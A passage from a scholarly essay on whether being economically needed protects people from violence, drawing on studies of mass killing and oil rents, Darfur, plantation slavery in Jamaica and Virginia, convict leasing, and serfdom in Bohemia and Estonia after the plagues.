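The country-level results are less secure. Esteban and colleagues had no direct measure of worker productivity, so they used GDP per head. That figure includes oil income, so a country with oil can appear to have productive workers when it does not. Richer countries also tend to have better courts, more disciplined armies and more democracy, any of which might prevent massacres. The GDP result is also fragile, and a few countries drive the estimates. The estimates do not include country fixed effects, which would restrict the comparison to changes within each country.

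Hoeffler also objects that the data mix killings by governments with killings by rebels. Oil companies usually work with governments and stay out of rebel territory, so a ruler may want an oilfield for himself, but that motive doesn't explain massacres by rebels who could not sell the oil.

Other researchers have not consistently found these patterns. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol examined genocides between 1960 and 1999 and found no significant link with resource income, while Besançon found some evidence for one. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat went back to 1820 and found that the risk of mass killing rose with income before it fell. When they excluded the nineteenth century, the risk simply fell as income rose. Earlier, Rummel and Harff found no significant role for economic development after controlling for other factors. Hoeffler, reviewing these studies, finds only weak evidence that richer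 countries are less prone to mass atrocities. The evidence on democracy is stronger, but rich countries are more often democratic and few studies separate the effects of income and democracy.

### Armed groups that need civilians

The dependence of armies on civilians is easier to observe than the value of labour. In a civil war both sides take recruits, food, shelter and information from the people around them. An armed group that gets its money elsewhere depends on those people less, and several of the studies in Hoeffler's survey suggest that such groups treat civilians worse.

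The studies find that rebels commit more violence against civilians when a foreign state funds them. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood found less abuse where the sponsor was a democracy and more where there were several sponsors, none of which could restrain the group alone. Azam and Hoeffler found that African countries receiving more aid produced more refugees, which they used as a sign of violence. They read this as evidence that aid frees government armies from relying on civilians, though donors may also send more aid to countries in crisis. Querido found that African governments were more violent towards civilians in places with oil or river-bed diamonds.

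In a separate study of rebel groups, Wood found that foreign money increased the killing but income from gemstones or drugs did not. Rebels also killed civilians when they had moderate popular support, because sympathy alone did not bring in enough recruits and commanders forced people to join. These groups were coercing people they needed, as happened at Marange.

Dependence can also endanger civilians when the state's enemies are the ones who depend on them. The political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 for mass killings of more than 50,000 people by states. Such killings were more likely when the enemy fought as guerrillas, and more likely still when those guerrillas were strong and had active civilian support. Guerrillas live off the population, so an army that cannot catch them may destroy the villages that feed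 them. The villagers' usefulness may protect them from the guerrillas, but it makes them a target for the government. A government's restraint therefore depends partly on whether its enemies need the population more than it does.

Zhukov (2023) offers a reason why such governments escalate instead of stopping at a few massacres. Using detailed data from Chechnya and comparing conflicts within 71 countries, he found that state violence provokes more rebellion at low and moderate levels but suppresses it at extreme levels, once the rebels can no longer recruit. A government that kills some people may face a worse rebellion than one that kills nobody, and be tempted to escalate to mass killing, though many governments are unable or unwilling to go that far.

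A ruler doesn't need many people to carry out mass killing. Hoeffler cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of the perpetrators in Rwanda caused 83 per cent of the deaths. Leaders in Rwanda and Bosnia had trouble getting regular soldiers to kill civilians, so they recruited thugs instead, some of them straight from prison. Even a ruler who must keep his armed men content, like Hume's emperor, may therefore have to satisfy only a small group.

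### Darfur

War broke out in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, in early 2003. Rebels drawn mainly from the Fur, Zaghawa and Masalit peoples attacked government posts. The government responded with bombing and with Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, who burned villages, killed and raped their inhabitants and drove the survivors away. Around 300,000 people may have died, most of them from disease and hunger after they fled.

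The setting in Darfur resembles the one in which Esteban and colleagues expect mass killing. Sudan had begun to export oil in 1999, mostly from fields in the south, and the government's oil rents were growing. It collected little from Darfur's farmers, who worked dry land by hand, so losing their harvests would have little effect on its budget. The rebels were strong enough to demand a share of power and money.

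The history before 2003 fits less well. Sudan's government had already killed civilians on a vast scale in its war against southern rebels, which began in 1983, long before it earned anything from exporting oil. Hope of controlling the southern oilfields may have been one of its reasons, but a government can evidently kill on this scale while it is poor and has no large rent to protect.

Olsson and Siba (2013), in *Ethnic cleansing or resource struggle in Darfur?*, used data on 530 villages in south-west Darfur to find out which ones the Janjaweed attacked. The militias concentrated on villages where the main rebel tribes were in the majority. Good land and access to water also made an attack more likely, but ethnic make-up consistently had the larger effect. The Janjaweed may have attacked these villages out of ethnic hatred or for military reasons, because the rebels came from those tribes.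 A variable that records only the tribe cannot separate the two motives.

In the same villages, Olsson and Valsecchi (2010) found in *Quantifying Ethnic Cleansing* that 57 per cent of the targeted groups' population had fled, and that these groups' share of the total had dropped from 70 to 46 per cent. Flight alone would have reduced their share only to about 50 per cent, which implies that the other groups grew by almost a fifth and suggests that newcomers moved in. Darfur's farmers could be replaced on their own fields, and the militias and their followers gained from replacing them, so the government could reward its fighters with land instead of money.

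Former allies later fought their neighbours for control of gold. According to Prendergast, Ismail and Kumar's advocacy report *The Economics of Ethnic Cleansing in Darfur* (2013), Janjaweed forces were again clearing resource-rich areas of their inhabitants. Early in 2013 they fought the Beni Hussein over the gold mines at Jebel Amer and displaced thousands of people. The Beni Hussein are Arabs, unlike the groups the militias had targeted ten years earlier. As at Marange, the work there requires many diggers, but this did little to protect the people already digging. In April 2026 the American Academy in Berlin (2026) described mass atrocities in Sudan as ongoing.

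### Rival explanations

Valentino's work supports a strategic theory in which leaders choose mass killing as a means of winning, and labour plays no role. On this view, the Fur and Zaghawa died because their villages sustained a rebellion that the army could not otherwise defeat. The theory explains why the killing began within months of the rebel attacks, when the farmers' economic value had not suddenly changed, but not why the Sudanese government treated entire peoples as the enemy when many villages had no rebels.

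The sociologist Michael Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* that murderous cleansing becomes likely when two ethnic groups both claim a state on the same territory and each has some prospect of achieving it. Darfur partly fits this theory. Landless herders and settled farmers disputed ancestral homelands, but the main rebel movements wanted a share in governing Sudan, not a separate state for one group. If Mann is right, we would expect a struggle for land and power whether or not anyone needed the farmers' labour.

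A third explanation puts more weight on what leaders believe. In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), the political scientist Scott Straus criticised theories of genocide for neglecting countries where it could have happened but did not. He later compared Rwanda and Sudan, where there was genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which went through serious crises without it. In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, he finds that leaders' ideas of whom the nation belongs to, which he calls founding narratives, shape how they use violence in war. Leaders who believe that the state exists for one group see rebels from another group as a threat to the nation, and can come to treat everyone in the rebels' group as a rebel. Staniland (2016), in a review of the book, stresses that Straus thinks ideology leads to genocide only when events in the war push leaders towards escalation.

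Mali makes a useful comparison with Darfur. In the early 1990s Tuareg rebels fought the government in Mali's desert north, which gave the state little revenue. If mass killing happened mainly because states did not need the victims, the Tuareg should have been in as much danger as the Fur. Soldiers and militias did murder Tuareg and Arab civilians, but the government negotiated and the war ended in 1996. The economic model can still explain the difference, because Mali had no oil and its rebels were a much smaller threat. Straus's account of ideas can also explain it.

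Straus, summarising his research in *Killing Campaigns*, also lists certain economic structures among the things that give leaders a reason to moderate violence. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, depends heavily on cocoa, and migrants from the country's north and from neighbouring states do much of the work on the farms. A campaign to exterminate them would have wrecked the harvest that paid for the state. *Genocide Restraint*, a study of ethnic minorities in Africa, develops this into a theory in which the cost of genocide to the state depends on its sources of revenue and the minority's role in the economy.

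In all these theories, a leader's reasons for killing have to outweigh what he loses by it, and Cambodia shows how large a loss some leaders will accept. Between 1975 and 1979 the communist Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and forced the population to grow rice. The country had almost no resource rent, so the regime depended on labour about as completely as a government can. Yet it killed, starved or worked to death some 1.5 to 2 million of roughly 8 million people, including many it had sent to the fields. Easily available replacements cannot explain this, because the regime had sealed its borders and had no other source of workers.

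## Plantation slavery in the Americas

Planters in the Americas depended on labour almost as completely as the Khmer Rouge did, but they could replace the workers they killed for as long as ships brought captives from Africa. Burnard (2023), in *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*, puts Jamaica's population in 1754 at about 120,000 enslaved people and no more than 10,000 white people. Enslaved people made up about 40 per cent of the island's wealth. If dependence on labour protects people anywhere, it should have protected them here, because an owner had more to lose from a death than a ruler who lives on taxes. The owner took most of what the worker produced and had often paid for the worker in advance.

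### Law and force

Owners could not have held so many people captive without government support. In 1661 Barbados passed a slave code that described Africans as "an heathenish, brutish and an uncertaine dangerous kinde of people", unfit for English law. The island's militia kept enslaved people under control. In Jamaica, runaways known as Maroons held out in the mountains until 1739, when the colony recognised their autonomy in return for their help in catching other runaways. On the North American mainland, patrols of white men stopped Black people on the roads at night and whipped those without a pass.

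Some lawmakers assumed that owners had a reason to protect their slaves. A Virginia act of 1669 excused a master who killed a slave while punishing resistance, on the grounds that nobody would deliberately destroy his own property. The legislators used this assumption to justify removing a legal protection. Virginia and Jamaica also came to compensate owners for slaves whom the courts executed, which shifted much of the financial loss from the owner to the colony.

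Many Caribbean owners lived in Britain and left punishment to employees, who lost nothing directly when a worker died. Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in western Jamaica, whipped most of the men on his estate at least once in 1756. During that year's drought, he punished hungry people for eating sugar cane by putting excrement in their mouths and gagging them. His salary came from the crop, and he was badly outnumbered and afraid.

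Being useful could even put enslaved people in danger. In 1780 Caesar, an enslaved supervisor on another Jamaican estate, wrote to his owner in Scotland that he had pushed some men under a white carpenter to work harder. The carpenter resented the interference and complained to the overseer, who crushed Caesar's thumbs in a screw, had him flogged with 200 lashes, later repeated the flogging, and sent him to work in the fields. The punishment protected a white employee's authority but deprived the owner of a good supervisor. The owner ignored Caesar's letter.

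### Jamaica and Virginia

Dunn's *A Tale of Two Plantations* compares the two largest slave societies that the British founded in the Americas, whose populations developed in opposite directions.

| | Jamaica | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Africans brought in and kept | over 800,000 (1655–1807) | about 101,000 (1607–1778) |
| Enslaved people in 1807 | 355,000 | 380,000 |
| Free people of African origin in 1807 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

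Jamaica's Black population in 1807 was less than half the number of Africans its planters had bought, while Virginia's was about four times the number bought there. Sheridan's *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* gives a lower count than Dunn's, 634,588 Africans kept on the island, but it relies on customs records, which miss smuggled captives and begin almost half a century later than Dunn's total. Even by Sheridan's count, Jamaica's Black population in 1807 was far smaller than the number of Africans kept there.

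Dunn also followed one estate in each place. At Mesopotamia, a Jamaican sugar estate, managers recorded 420 births and 751 deaths between 1762 and 1833, and the owners bought 415 people to make up for the losses. About ten people died each year in a population that ranged from 238 to 421, a death rate of roughly 3 per cent. The true rate was higher, because managers often left babies who died within days out of the records. Thistlewood's diaries record 121 live births in 37 years. At least 51 of the children died before the age of seven, and only 15 definitely reached that age.

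Mesopotamia did keep some people who could no longer work. A woman named Love spent some forty years in the field gang and another thirty not working before she died at about 83. Fear of losing her labour can't explain why anyone fed her in those last decades, so custom or her family may have mattered more.

At Mount Airy, a Virginia plantation, births exceeded deaths by 293 between 1809 and 1863. The owners treated this increase as income, selling some people and sending more than 200 to the cotton lands 800 miles away, often breaking up families. In the southern United States before the Civil War, the enslaved population grew because women had many children, even though 46 per cent of enslaved people died before the age of 15, compared with 28 per cent of southern whites.

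### Why sugar estates were so deadly

The historian Michael Tadman attributes the early deaths and low birth rates of enslaved people on sugar estates to the crop itself. Mills had to crush the cane soon after cutting, so people worked around the clock during the harvest. Witnesses told the US Treasury in 1846 that people worked eighteen hours a day for about seventy days during the boiling season. Planters wanted strong young men for this work and bought about two men for every woman. Exhausted adults died early, and the few women on the estates bore few healthy children.

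His best evidence comes from southern Louisiana, the one part of the United States that grew much sugar. In the 1850s the enslaved population of its sugar parishes would have shrunk by about 13 per cent without new purchases, while the enslaved population nationally grew by more than 23 per cent. This comparison helps assess three rival explanations.

- Disease. The historian Philip Curtin stressed that Africans met unfamiliar illnesses, which killed perhaps a third of them within a year or so of landing. But Louisiana's sugar planters bought people born in America. Nearby cotton parishes had just as much malaria, and the women there had many children.
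- Breastfeeding. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that African mothers in the Caribbean nursed for two years or more, which delayed the next pregnancy. Women on Louisiana's sugar estates had no closer ties to Africa than other enslaved Americans, yet they also had few children.
- Diet. Fogel and Engerman believed that good food helped the American population to grow, because the men in their samples averaged 67 inches tall. Tadman replies that slave traders and army recruiters picked taller men. Lists made for sewing shirts on two plantations give an average of 64.6 inches, though they cover only 55 men.

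Diet may still have mattered in Jamaica. In *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, Morgan (2006) blames poor food as well as sugar work for the low number of births. About half of enslaved women in the British Caribbean in the mid-eighteenth century never had a child, compared with a tenth in the United States.

The shortage of women explains less than the work does. By Tadman's own estimates, missing children account for 56 per cent of the gap between Louisiana's sugar parishes and the rest of the country, and the shortage of women accounts for 40 per cent of the missing children. The shortage therefore explains only about a fifth of the gap. Jamaican estates also had a higher share of women than the slave ships did. Paton (2007), in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807*, cites probate records in which men were only 52 or 53 per cent of the enslaved.

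Evidence from places that grew little sugar supports Tadman. *Patterns and Determinants of Mortality Among the Enslaved Population of Curaçao, 1839–1863* (Metzlar and Diepgrond, 2024) found that births exceeded deaths on Curaçao, a dry Caribbean island, mainly because death rates were low. Cotton and tobacco planters needed enslaved workers as much as sugar planters did, but sugar planters gained more by exhausting them.

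### What a replacement cost

Planters faced the same choice as the mine owner after the road opened, and slave prices show how it came out. Suppose an owner has 100 workers and can drive them harder. Each would produce an extra £5 a year, or £500 in all, but the yearly risk of death would rise by 3 percentage points, so three more people would die each year. If a replacement costs *P*, harder driving pays whenever

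3*P* < 500,

that is, whenever a replacement costs less than about £167.

Enslaved people in the British Caribbean sold for about £50 on average in the 1770s, according to Burnard. At that price the three deaths would cost the owner £150, and he would gain £350 a year. If a third of new arrivals died in their first year, he would have to buy three people to end up with two, so each lasting replacement would cost £75. The three deaths would then cost him £225, and he would still gain £275 a year.

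The owner would also lose some births, but a one-year-old in the British West Indies sold for only 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an adult man, or at most £5 if a man cost £50. Even if overwork prevented ten births a year, he would lose no more than £50. Sheridan and Morgan agree that planters thought it cheaper to buy an adult than to raise a child. Suppose raising a child to working age cost £200. An owner who could not buy adults would then lose £600 a year through the three extra deaths, and it would be more profitable for him to work people less hard.

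The value of the extra work matters as much as the price of a worker. If driving enslaved people harder added £10 a year per person instead of £5, it would be profitable until a replacement cost £333. This may be why sugar work remained deadly in Louisiana, where planters paid far more for American-born workers than Jamaican planters had paid for Africans.

Planters did not always act on this calculation. In the second half of the eighteenth century, enslaved people became more expensive and sugar became cheaper, which should have led owners to drive them less hard. Instead, Burnard reports, owners drove them harder, and output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810. Many estates were deep in debt, and an owner who has to pay his creditors this year may wear out workers he will need later.

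Historians also disagree about whether survival improved as the price of enslaved people rose. Sheridan estimates that deaths in Jamaica exceeded births by 3.5 per cent of the population a year in the second quarter of the eighteenth century, 2.7 per cent in the third and 2.0 per cent in the fourth. Burnard's figures show the loss growing from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent between the second quarter and the third. Sheridan's estimates fit the idea that owners treat more expensive workers better, but Burnard's contradict it.

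### After the slave trade ended

Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807. After that, a planter could replace a dead worker only by buying someone from another owner in the colonies or by waiting for a child to grow up. If cheap replacements had made the estates so deadly, conditions should have improved.

Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986) shows that the enslaved population fell from 775,000 in 1807, when Britain abolished its slave trade, to 665,000 in 1834, when slavery formally ended. At first sight, this suggests that planters did not treat enslaved people better once they could no longer replace them with new captives from Africa. But the end of the trade also made the population older, because young Africans were no longer arriving and those already in the colonies were ageing. In one part of British Guiana, the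 average age rose from 25 to 30 between 1817 and 1832.

In *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, Ward (2022) separated the African-born from the Jamaican-born in the island's slave registers. He found that the excess of deaths over births came mainly from the last ageing Africans. By the late 1820s the Jamaican-born were having enough children to replace themselves, and far more infants and young children were surviving. Because a child takes years to become a useful worker, Ward concludes that most owners were planning for the long term. In *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (2018), he found that Jamaican-born adults in workhouse records between 1788 and 1838 grew taller over time, a sign of better food or lighter work in childhood.

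Historians call the reforms of these decades "amelioration". A Jamaican law of 1792 excused women with six living children from hard labour, and a Leeward Islands code of 1798 limited pregnant women to light work from the fifth month, though managers often ignored such rules. Some estates paid mothers whose babies survived a month. The British government added its own programme in 1823. The encyclopedia entry *Amelioration* describes it as a relative failure that turned the antislavery movement towards immediate abolition.

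The timing of these laws makes 1807 a weaker test of whether replacement costs restrained planters. The first of them appeared in the 1790s, when British ships were carrying more Africans than in any other decade. Planters expected abolition and were trying to answer critics in Britain. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in the 2022 introduction to *The Sociology of Slavery* (1967), says they tried to improve conditions for that reason, then did more after 1807 because they needed births among the enslaved population. He also warns against judging Jamaican slavery by its last forty years.

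Adults may have gained little from the reforms. Paton notes that Jamaica's export crop production fell slightly between 1800 and 1834 while its enslaved population fell more, so output per person rose. Estates had few new machines, and she concludes that managers were making people work harder. Ward attributes the increase to better conditions and rewards instead. Higher output per worker is consistent with both explanations, because better-fed people can also produce more.

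The evidence about women supports Paton. With fewer men available, women became the majority in the field gangs of the older colonies. Higman notes that they dug cane holes and worked nights in the sugar factories just as men did, with some concessions during pregnancy and nursing. At Mesopotamia the owner stopped buying people from African ships in 1792, fifteen years before the law required it, and sent more women to the fields. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch* reports that women who came to the estate after that date had a 55 to 75 per cent higher risk of death than women who came earlier. The full study, Forster and Smith's *Surviving slavery*, found no such change for men and estimates that continuous field work shortened a person's life on the estate by about 30 per cent. However, the owner still bought people from other Jamaican estates, and some of the later arrivals may already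 have been in poor health.

Ward and Paton may both be right. An owner who cannot buy adults has a reason to keep infants alive, but he also has fewer workers and wants more work from each.

The need for births gave managers a new reason to punish women. Planters thought long breastfeeding delayed pregnancy, so they pressed mothers to wean at about a year. Most of the evidence of conflict over weaning dates from apprenticeship, the system of forced labour that replaced slavery between 1834 and 1838. Two women who refused to wean children of 19 and 29 months spent 14 nights locked in a plantation cell.

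The state still killed rebels after enslaved workers became more expensive. During the Jamaican revolt of 1760–61, soldiers, Maroons and courts killed about 500 enslaved people. In the revolt of 1831–32, when owners could no longer buy captives from Africa, the militia and army reportedly killed about 500 as well. The enslaved population had roughly doubled by then, so the share killed was about half as large, but the two revolts also differed in length and organisation.

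### Convicts for rent

The constitutional amendment that abolished American slavery in 1865 made an exception for people convicted of a crime. Southern states had little money for prisons, so they rented out prisoners to mines, railways and plantations. Brinkley's (1999) review of Matthew Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another* describes this system, called convict leasing, in every former Confederate state except Virginia. Employers paid a fee instead of a purchase price, and if a prisoner died, the state could send another. In the arithmetic above, the replacement cost was therefore close to zero, so employers could profit from working a prisoner to death for almost any extra output.

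Leased convicts died at far higher rates than enslaved people at Mesopotamia. In Alabama, a quarter of Black leased convicts died in 1873, and leased prisoners generally died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Convict Leasing* reports that, according to Alabama officials, more than 40 per cent of the state's convicts died in 1870. It also cites an 1887 Mississippi grand jury finding that more than a fifth of the convicts on one contract were dead or seriously ill within six months.

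These were probably among the worst cases, and 1873 was a cholera year in the South. But Mesopotamia's 3 per cent includes small children and old people, and a group of mostly working-age adults should normally have a lower death rate. Bad years alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

Texas assigned prisoners to work by race, sending Black prisoners to its sugar plantations and white and Latino prisoners to less dangerous jobs. Many of the prisoners were young and had long sentences. *The Convict Lease System* (1893), by the journalist Ida B. Wells, quotes figures for Texas in 1882, when 509 of the 2,378 convicts were under twenty and only two had sentences shorter than two years.

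State governments came to need this labour themselves. Leasing convicts brought in 10 per cent of Alabama's revenue in 1883 and 73 per cent in 1898, so its treasury gained from more convictions, whatever happened to the convicts. In Georgia average sentences grew much longer. Employers also used convicts against free workers. Where leasing came to Tennessee's coalfields, pay fell from $1.25 to 50 cents a ton, and the main mining company admitted that it used convicts chiefly to break strikes.

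Southern landowners still depended on Black workers, most of them sharecroppers and farm labourers, but leased convicts were too few for their deaths to threaten that labour supply. Georgia's leased convicts made up less than 0.1 per cent of its population around 1880. Newspapers exposed the abuses within two years of the start of leasing in each state, with little effect. Leasing ended in Georgia only after political reform, when the price employers had to bid for a convict reached the wage of a free worker.

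## Serfdom after the plagues of Europe

Jamaican planters and Southern mining companies could replace the workers they killed, but European lords could not after the Black Death of 1346–53, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Many of the survivors were serfs, peasants who held land from a lord, owed him unpaid work on his own fields and needed his permission to move away. Lords now needed each serf more, so if being needed protects people, serfs should have gained everywhere. They did in most of western Europe, where serfdom had declined by 1500. But in much of eastern Europe, lords demanded more unpaid work and tightened their control over people's movements, which historians call the second serfdom.

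### Free land and captive peasants

The economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour gives landowners a reason to take away people's freedom (*The Causes of Slavery*, 1969; published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, 1970).

Suppose any family can clear a farm and grow 20 sacks of grain a year, of which it needs 10 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer at least 20 sacks, but the family would grow only 20 on his land if it is similar, so he would earn nothing. Even if the government gives landowners all the land, they will bid against one another for scarce workers until wages approach 20 sacks. If the government forbids peasants to move, the bidding stops and the landowner can take up to 10 sacks from each family. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work, but not all three at once.

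The idea comes from a historian's account of Russia. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers with estates, because taxes could not support them. The conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better land, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. Landowners competed for those who stayed. Magnates favoured free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection. Soldiers with smaller estates lost workers to the magnates and pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants were free before 1550, but within a century the state had bound them to the land as serfs, because it needed an army and the soldiers depended on peasant labour.

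Domar admitted that his hypothesis could not explain England after the Black Death, where the government also tried to hold workers in place. The Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 required able-bodied people under sixty who had no land or trade of their own to accept work at the usual pre-plague wages. Anyone who left before the agreed term ended risked prison. Parliament fixed wages in the Statute of Labourers of 1351, and in 1388 it forbade labourers to leave their district without a sealed letter. Officials could put workers who left without one in the stocks.

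Wages still rose, and serfdom declined. Domar judged Richard's measures half-hearted and ineffective, and guessed that the landowners had been divided. Plague must have killed a larger share of the peasants on some estates than on others. Lords who had lost the most would have welcomed runaways from other estates, while lords who had lost few would have wanted the law to keep workers on their estates.

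The historian Robert Brenner went further in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976). Population had fallen across the continent, yet serfdom declined in some countries and intensified in others, so he argued that a shortage of people could not explain either result. In his view, the struggle between lords and peasants, and the power each side had, decided the outcome. The essay set off a long controversy, collected in *The Brenner Debate* (1985).

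Brenner's comparison does not quite refute Domar, who expected labour scarcity to produce serfdom only where the government sided with landowners. But Domar could not explain why only some governments did so, which he called a serious weakness in his model. Lords in Bohemia and Russia were also not reacting directly to the Black Death, since Bohemia's main laws restricting peasants' movement date from 1450–1500 and Russia's from later still.

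### When scarcity raises coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that the same shock can have opposite results, and try to say when each will occur. In their model an extra unit of force, *g*, saves an employer *a* in wages on average, where *a* is the chance that the work succeeds. If force costs him *kg*²/2 in total, the next unit costs *kg*, and he stops adding force when

*kg* = *a*, or *g* = *a*/*k*.

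Where the courts protect workers, force is harder to use, so *k* is high and the lord uses little force. A lord who wants more effort uses more force, and force makes effort cheaper, so he demands more effort.

The effort the lord wants depends on the gap between the value of a successful worker's output and what the worker could earn elsewhere. A labour shortage can raise both, so coercion increases only if the gap widens. The figures below are invented.

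| | Value of output | Free wage | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 50 | 50 | |
| After it, with towns and empty farms to go to | 100 | 80 | 20 | falls |
| After it, with few towns and strong demand for grain abroad | 120 | 55 | 65 | rises |

Plague kills people who eat grain as well as people who grow it, so a shortage of workers does not necessarily make grain more expensive. Eastern lords, however, increasingly sold their grain to western Europe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this demand, together with the weakness of eastern towns, may explain why serfdom became harsher there. They did not measure either effect, so their answer to Brenner is plausible but untested.

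Their model also explains why one lord's force helps the others. Let *v* be the free wage, *q* the chance that a runaway falls into the hands of another coercive lord, and *G* the force that each lord uses. The worker's outside option is then

*u* = *v* − *G* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

The fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) is the average number of other lords a runaway meets before reaching freedom. If the free wage is 80 and *G* is 12, a worker's outside option is worth 76 when the chance of meeting another lord is one in four, and 44 when it is three in four.

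The model takes the lords' legal power as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a full account would have to explain how employers get the state to work for them, which is much of what Brenner asked. Coercion can also arise where labour is plentiful. They cite Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's finding that European colonisers were more likely to set up coercive institutions where local people were numerous. One possible reason is that a system of coercion costs less per head when it controls more people.

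### How states kept serfs in place

Lords gained as a group if nobody took in runaway serfs, but each gained individually by hiring one. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, describe how the state solved this problem in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. After the nobility's victory in the Hussite Wars of the early fifteenth century, the crown and parliament passed laws that let lords demand more labour and restrict movement. A serf needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and might also have to pay a fee or find a replacement. The state required lords to return and punish one another's runaways, who risked fines, prison, forced service and reprisals against their families.

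Lords also made each village collectively responsible for its labour dues. When someone left, the neighbours had to do more, so villages reported people who tried to leave. Peasant revolts broke out repeatedly between 1680 and 1775, and the state sent soldiers to help the lords put them down.

The rulers of Bohemia wanted taxes and recruits from the peasants, which gave them their own reason to moderate the lords' demands. But they had few officials in the countryside and depended on the lords to raise both, so they protected serfdom.

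In Estonia most lords were Baltic Germans, who were descended from medieval crusaders and made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the population. They judged serfs in their own courts, controlled access to the towns and returned one another's runaways. Serfs were easy to recognise because they spoke Estonian.

### Evidence from Estonia

Estonia provides the most direct test of how labour scarcity affected serfs who could not leave. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected thousands of labour contracts from registers of the unpaid work each household owed, and compared them with losses from three plagues. The population fell from 135,000 to 75,000 after the plague of the early 1600s, and from 400,000 to 170,000 after that of 1710–12. The toll of the 1657 plague is less certain.

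The comparison works because plague struck neighbouring manors so unevenly. In 1710–12 some lost nobody and others lost every serf. Raster found that soil, roads, livestock, population density and earlier conditions did not predict the deaths within a county. Plague also killed men and women, young and old, at similar rates, so it reduced the number of workers without much changing their mix of age and sex.

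He measured coercion as the days of work owed each week per *haken*, a unit of about six hectares. The table gives his estimates as the difference between two manors whose population losses were one standard deviation apart, roughly the usual spread between manors.

| Plague | Year of register | Manors | Average days owed per haken | Extra days on the harder-hit manor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1600s | 1638 | 99 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
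| 1657 | 1688 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| 1710–12 | 1732 | 460 | 27.5 | 2.2 |

At the average rate in 1732, a household with a quarter of a haken owed its lord about seven days of work a week, shared among its members. For the last plague, Raster could also use recorded deaths, which later arrivals could not mask. By this measure, the harder-hit manor demanded about 5.3 extra days a week per haken, a fifth more than the average.

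Labour scarcity raised coercion after all three plagues, which contradicts the idea that scarcity by itself makes lords gentler, but the first two effects are small. The average burden more than tripled between the 1638 and 1688 registers. Although the two registers cover different manors, local losses of people account for very little of the rise. The main cause affected Estonian manors generally, which is consistent with Brenner's emphasis on the lords' power. Raster also reports that scarcity raised coercion more where serfs had fewer outside options, but the paper's tables contain no estimate of this.

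### Evidence from Bohemia

Klein and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 11,336 villages listed in a Bohemian tax register of 1757. About 84 per cent of the villages owed unpaid labour, and the average village supplied 27 days of human work a week. They measured scarcity by arable land per household. Because the villages were all under the same national laws, the comparison avoids the differences between countries that had confused the debate. The estimates also allow for differences between estates.

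Something else might have affected both land per household in 1757 and labour dues, so for 5,199 villages Klein and colleagues used only the part of land per household that they could predict from a survey of 1654. Villages with more land per household owed more labour. Where land was scarcest, 10 per cent more land per household meant almost 4 per cent more human labour, but the effect shrank to zero in the 5 per cent of villages with the most land. When they also counted the work of draught animals, 10 per cent more land per household meant at least 5 per cent more work in nearly 95 per cent of villages. They suspect the effect was stronger with animals included because lords could more easily check whether a serf had sent his oxen than whether he was working hard.

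These results support Domar less than they seem to. Bohemian lords set labour dues partly by the size of a family's holding, and only the larger holdings owed animal labour. A family with more land may therefore have worked more only because it owed more rent. If its land rose by 10 per cent and its human labour by 4 per cent, it worked fewer days per hectare. Raster's finding avoids this problem because he measures labour relative to land.

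Towns did little to help Bohemian serfs. Only 3 or 4 per cent of people lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17 to 19 per cent in western Europe, and 43 per cent of serfs lived on estates with no town at all. Forced labour was higher near larger market towns outside the estate, though Klein and colleagues do not claim that the towns caused it. Towns could give lords somewhere to sell their grain and beer. They could protect workers only if they admitted them, and townspeople used their privileges to shut out rural craftsmen.

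### Workers who could leave and workers who could not

In an ordinary labour market, a worker usually does better with a more productive employer, who can afford to pay more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts that a coerced worker does worse with one, because a more productive employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it. Being valuable protects workers only if they can take their labour to someone else, so the model also implies that coerced workers have reason to avoid skills that make them more useful to their current lord, and to learn ones that would help them elsewhere.

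Labour coercion did not end with serfdom, even in the west. In nineteenth-century Britain, the Master and Servant Acts allowed employers to prosecute workers who broke their contracts by leaving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study of these laws by Naidu and Yuchtman, whose results fit the prediction that higher demand for labour increases coercion.

Being needed gave captive workers some protection. Domar notes that Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working half their time or less for themselves. A lord had reason to leave them enough to live on, as the mine owner did when nobody could reach his valley. But this did not guarantee food in a bad year. During the famine of 1695–97, people starved in Estonia while its ports kept shipping grain to Sweden.

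Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, after peasant revolts and some pressure from reformers. Former serfs could then move if they registered with the police, though most still owed labour as rent. Raster traced their moves and found that they went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days of labour per haken each week than the ones they left.

Domar predicted that lords would lose interest in owning people once population growth made labour cheap, and that serfs would then become free "provided they stay poor". Estonia's population had returned to its pre-plague level by 1772, more than forty years before abolition. After abolition, the lords kept the land and evicted many peasants, and living standards fell in the following decades. Labour dues remained legal until 1849 in Livonia, the southern province, and 1856 in the north.

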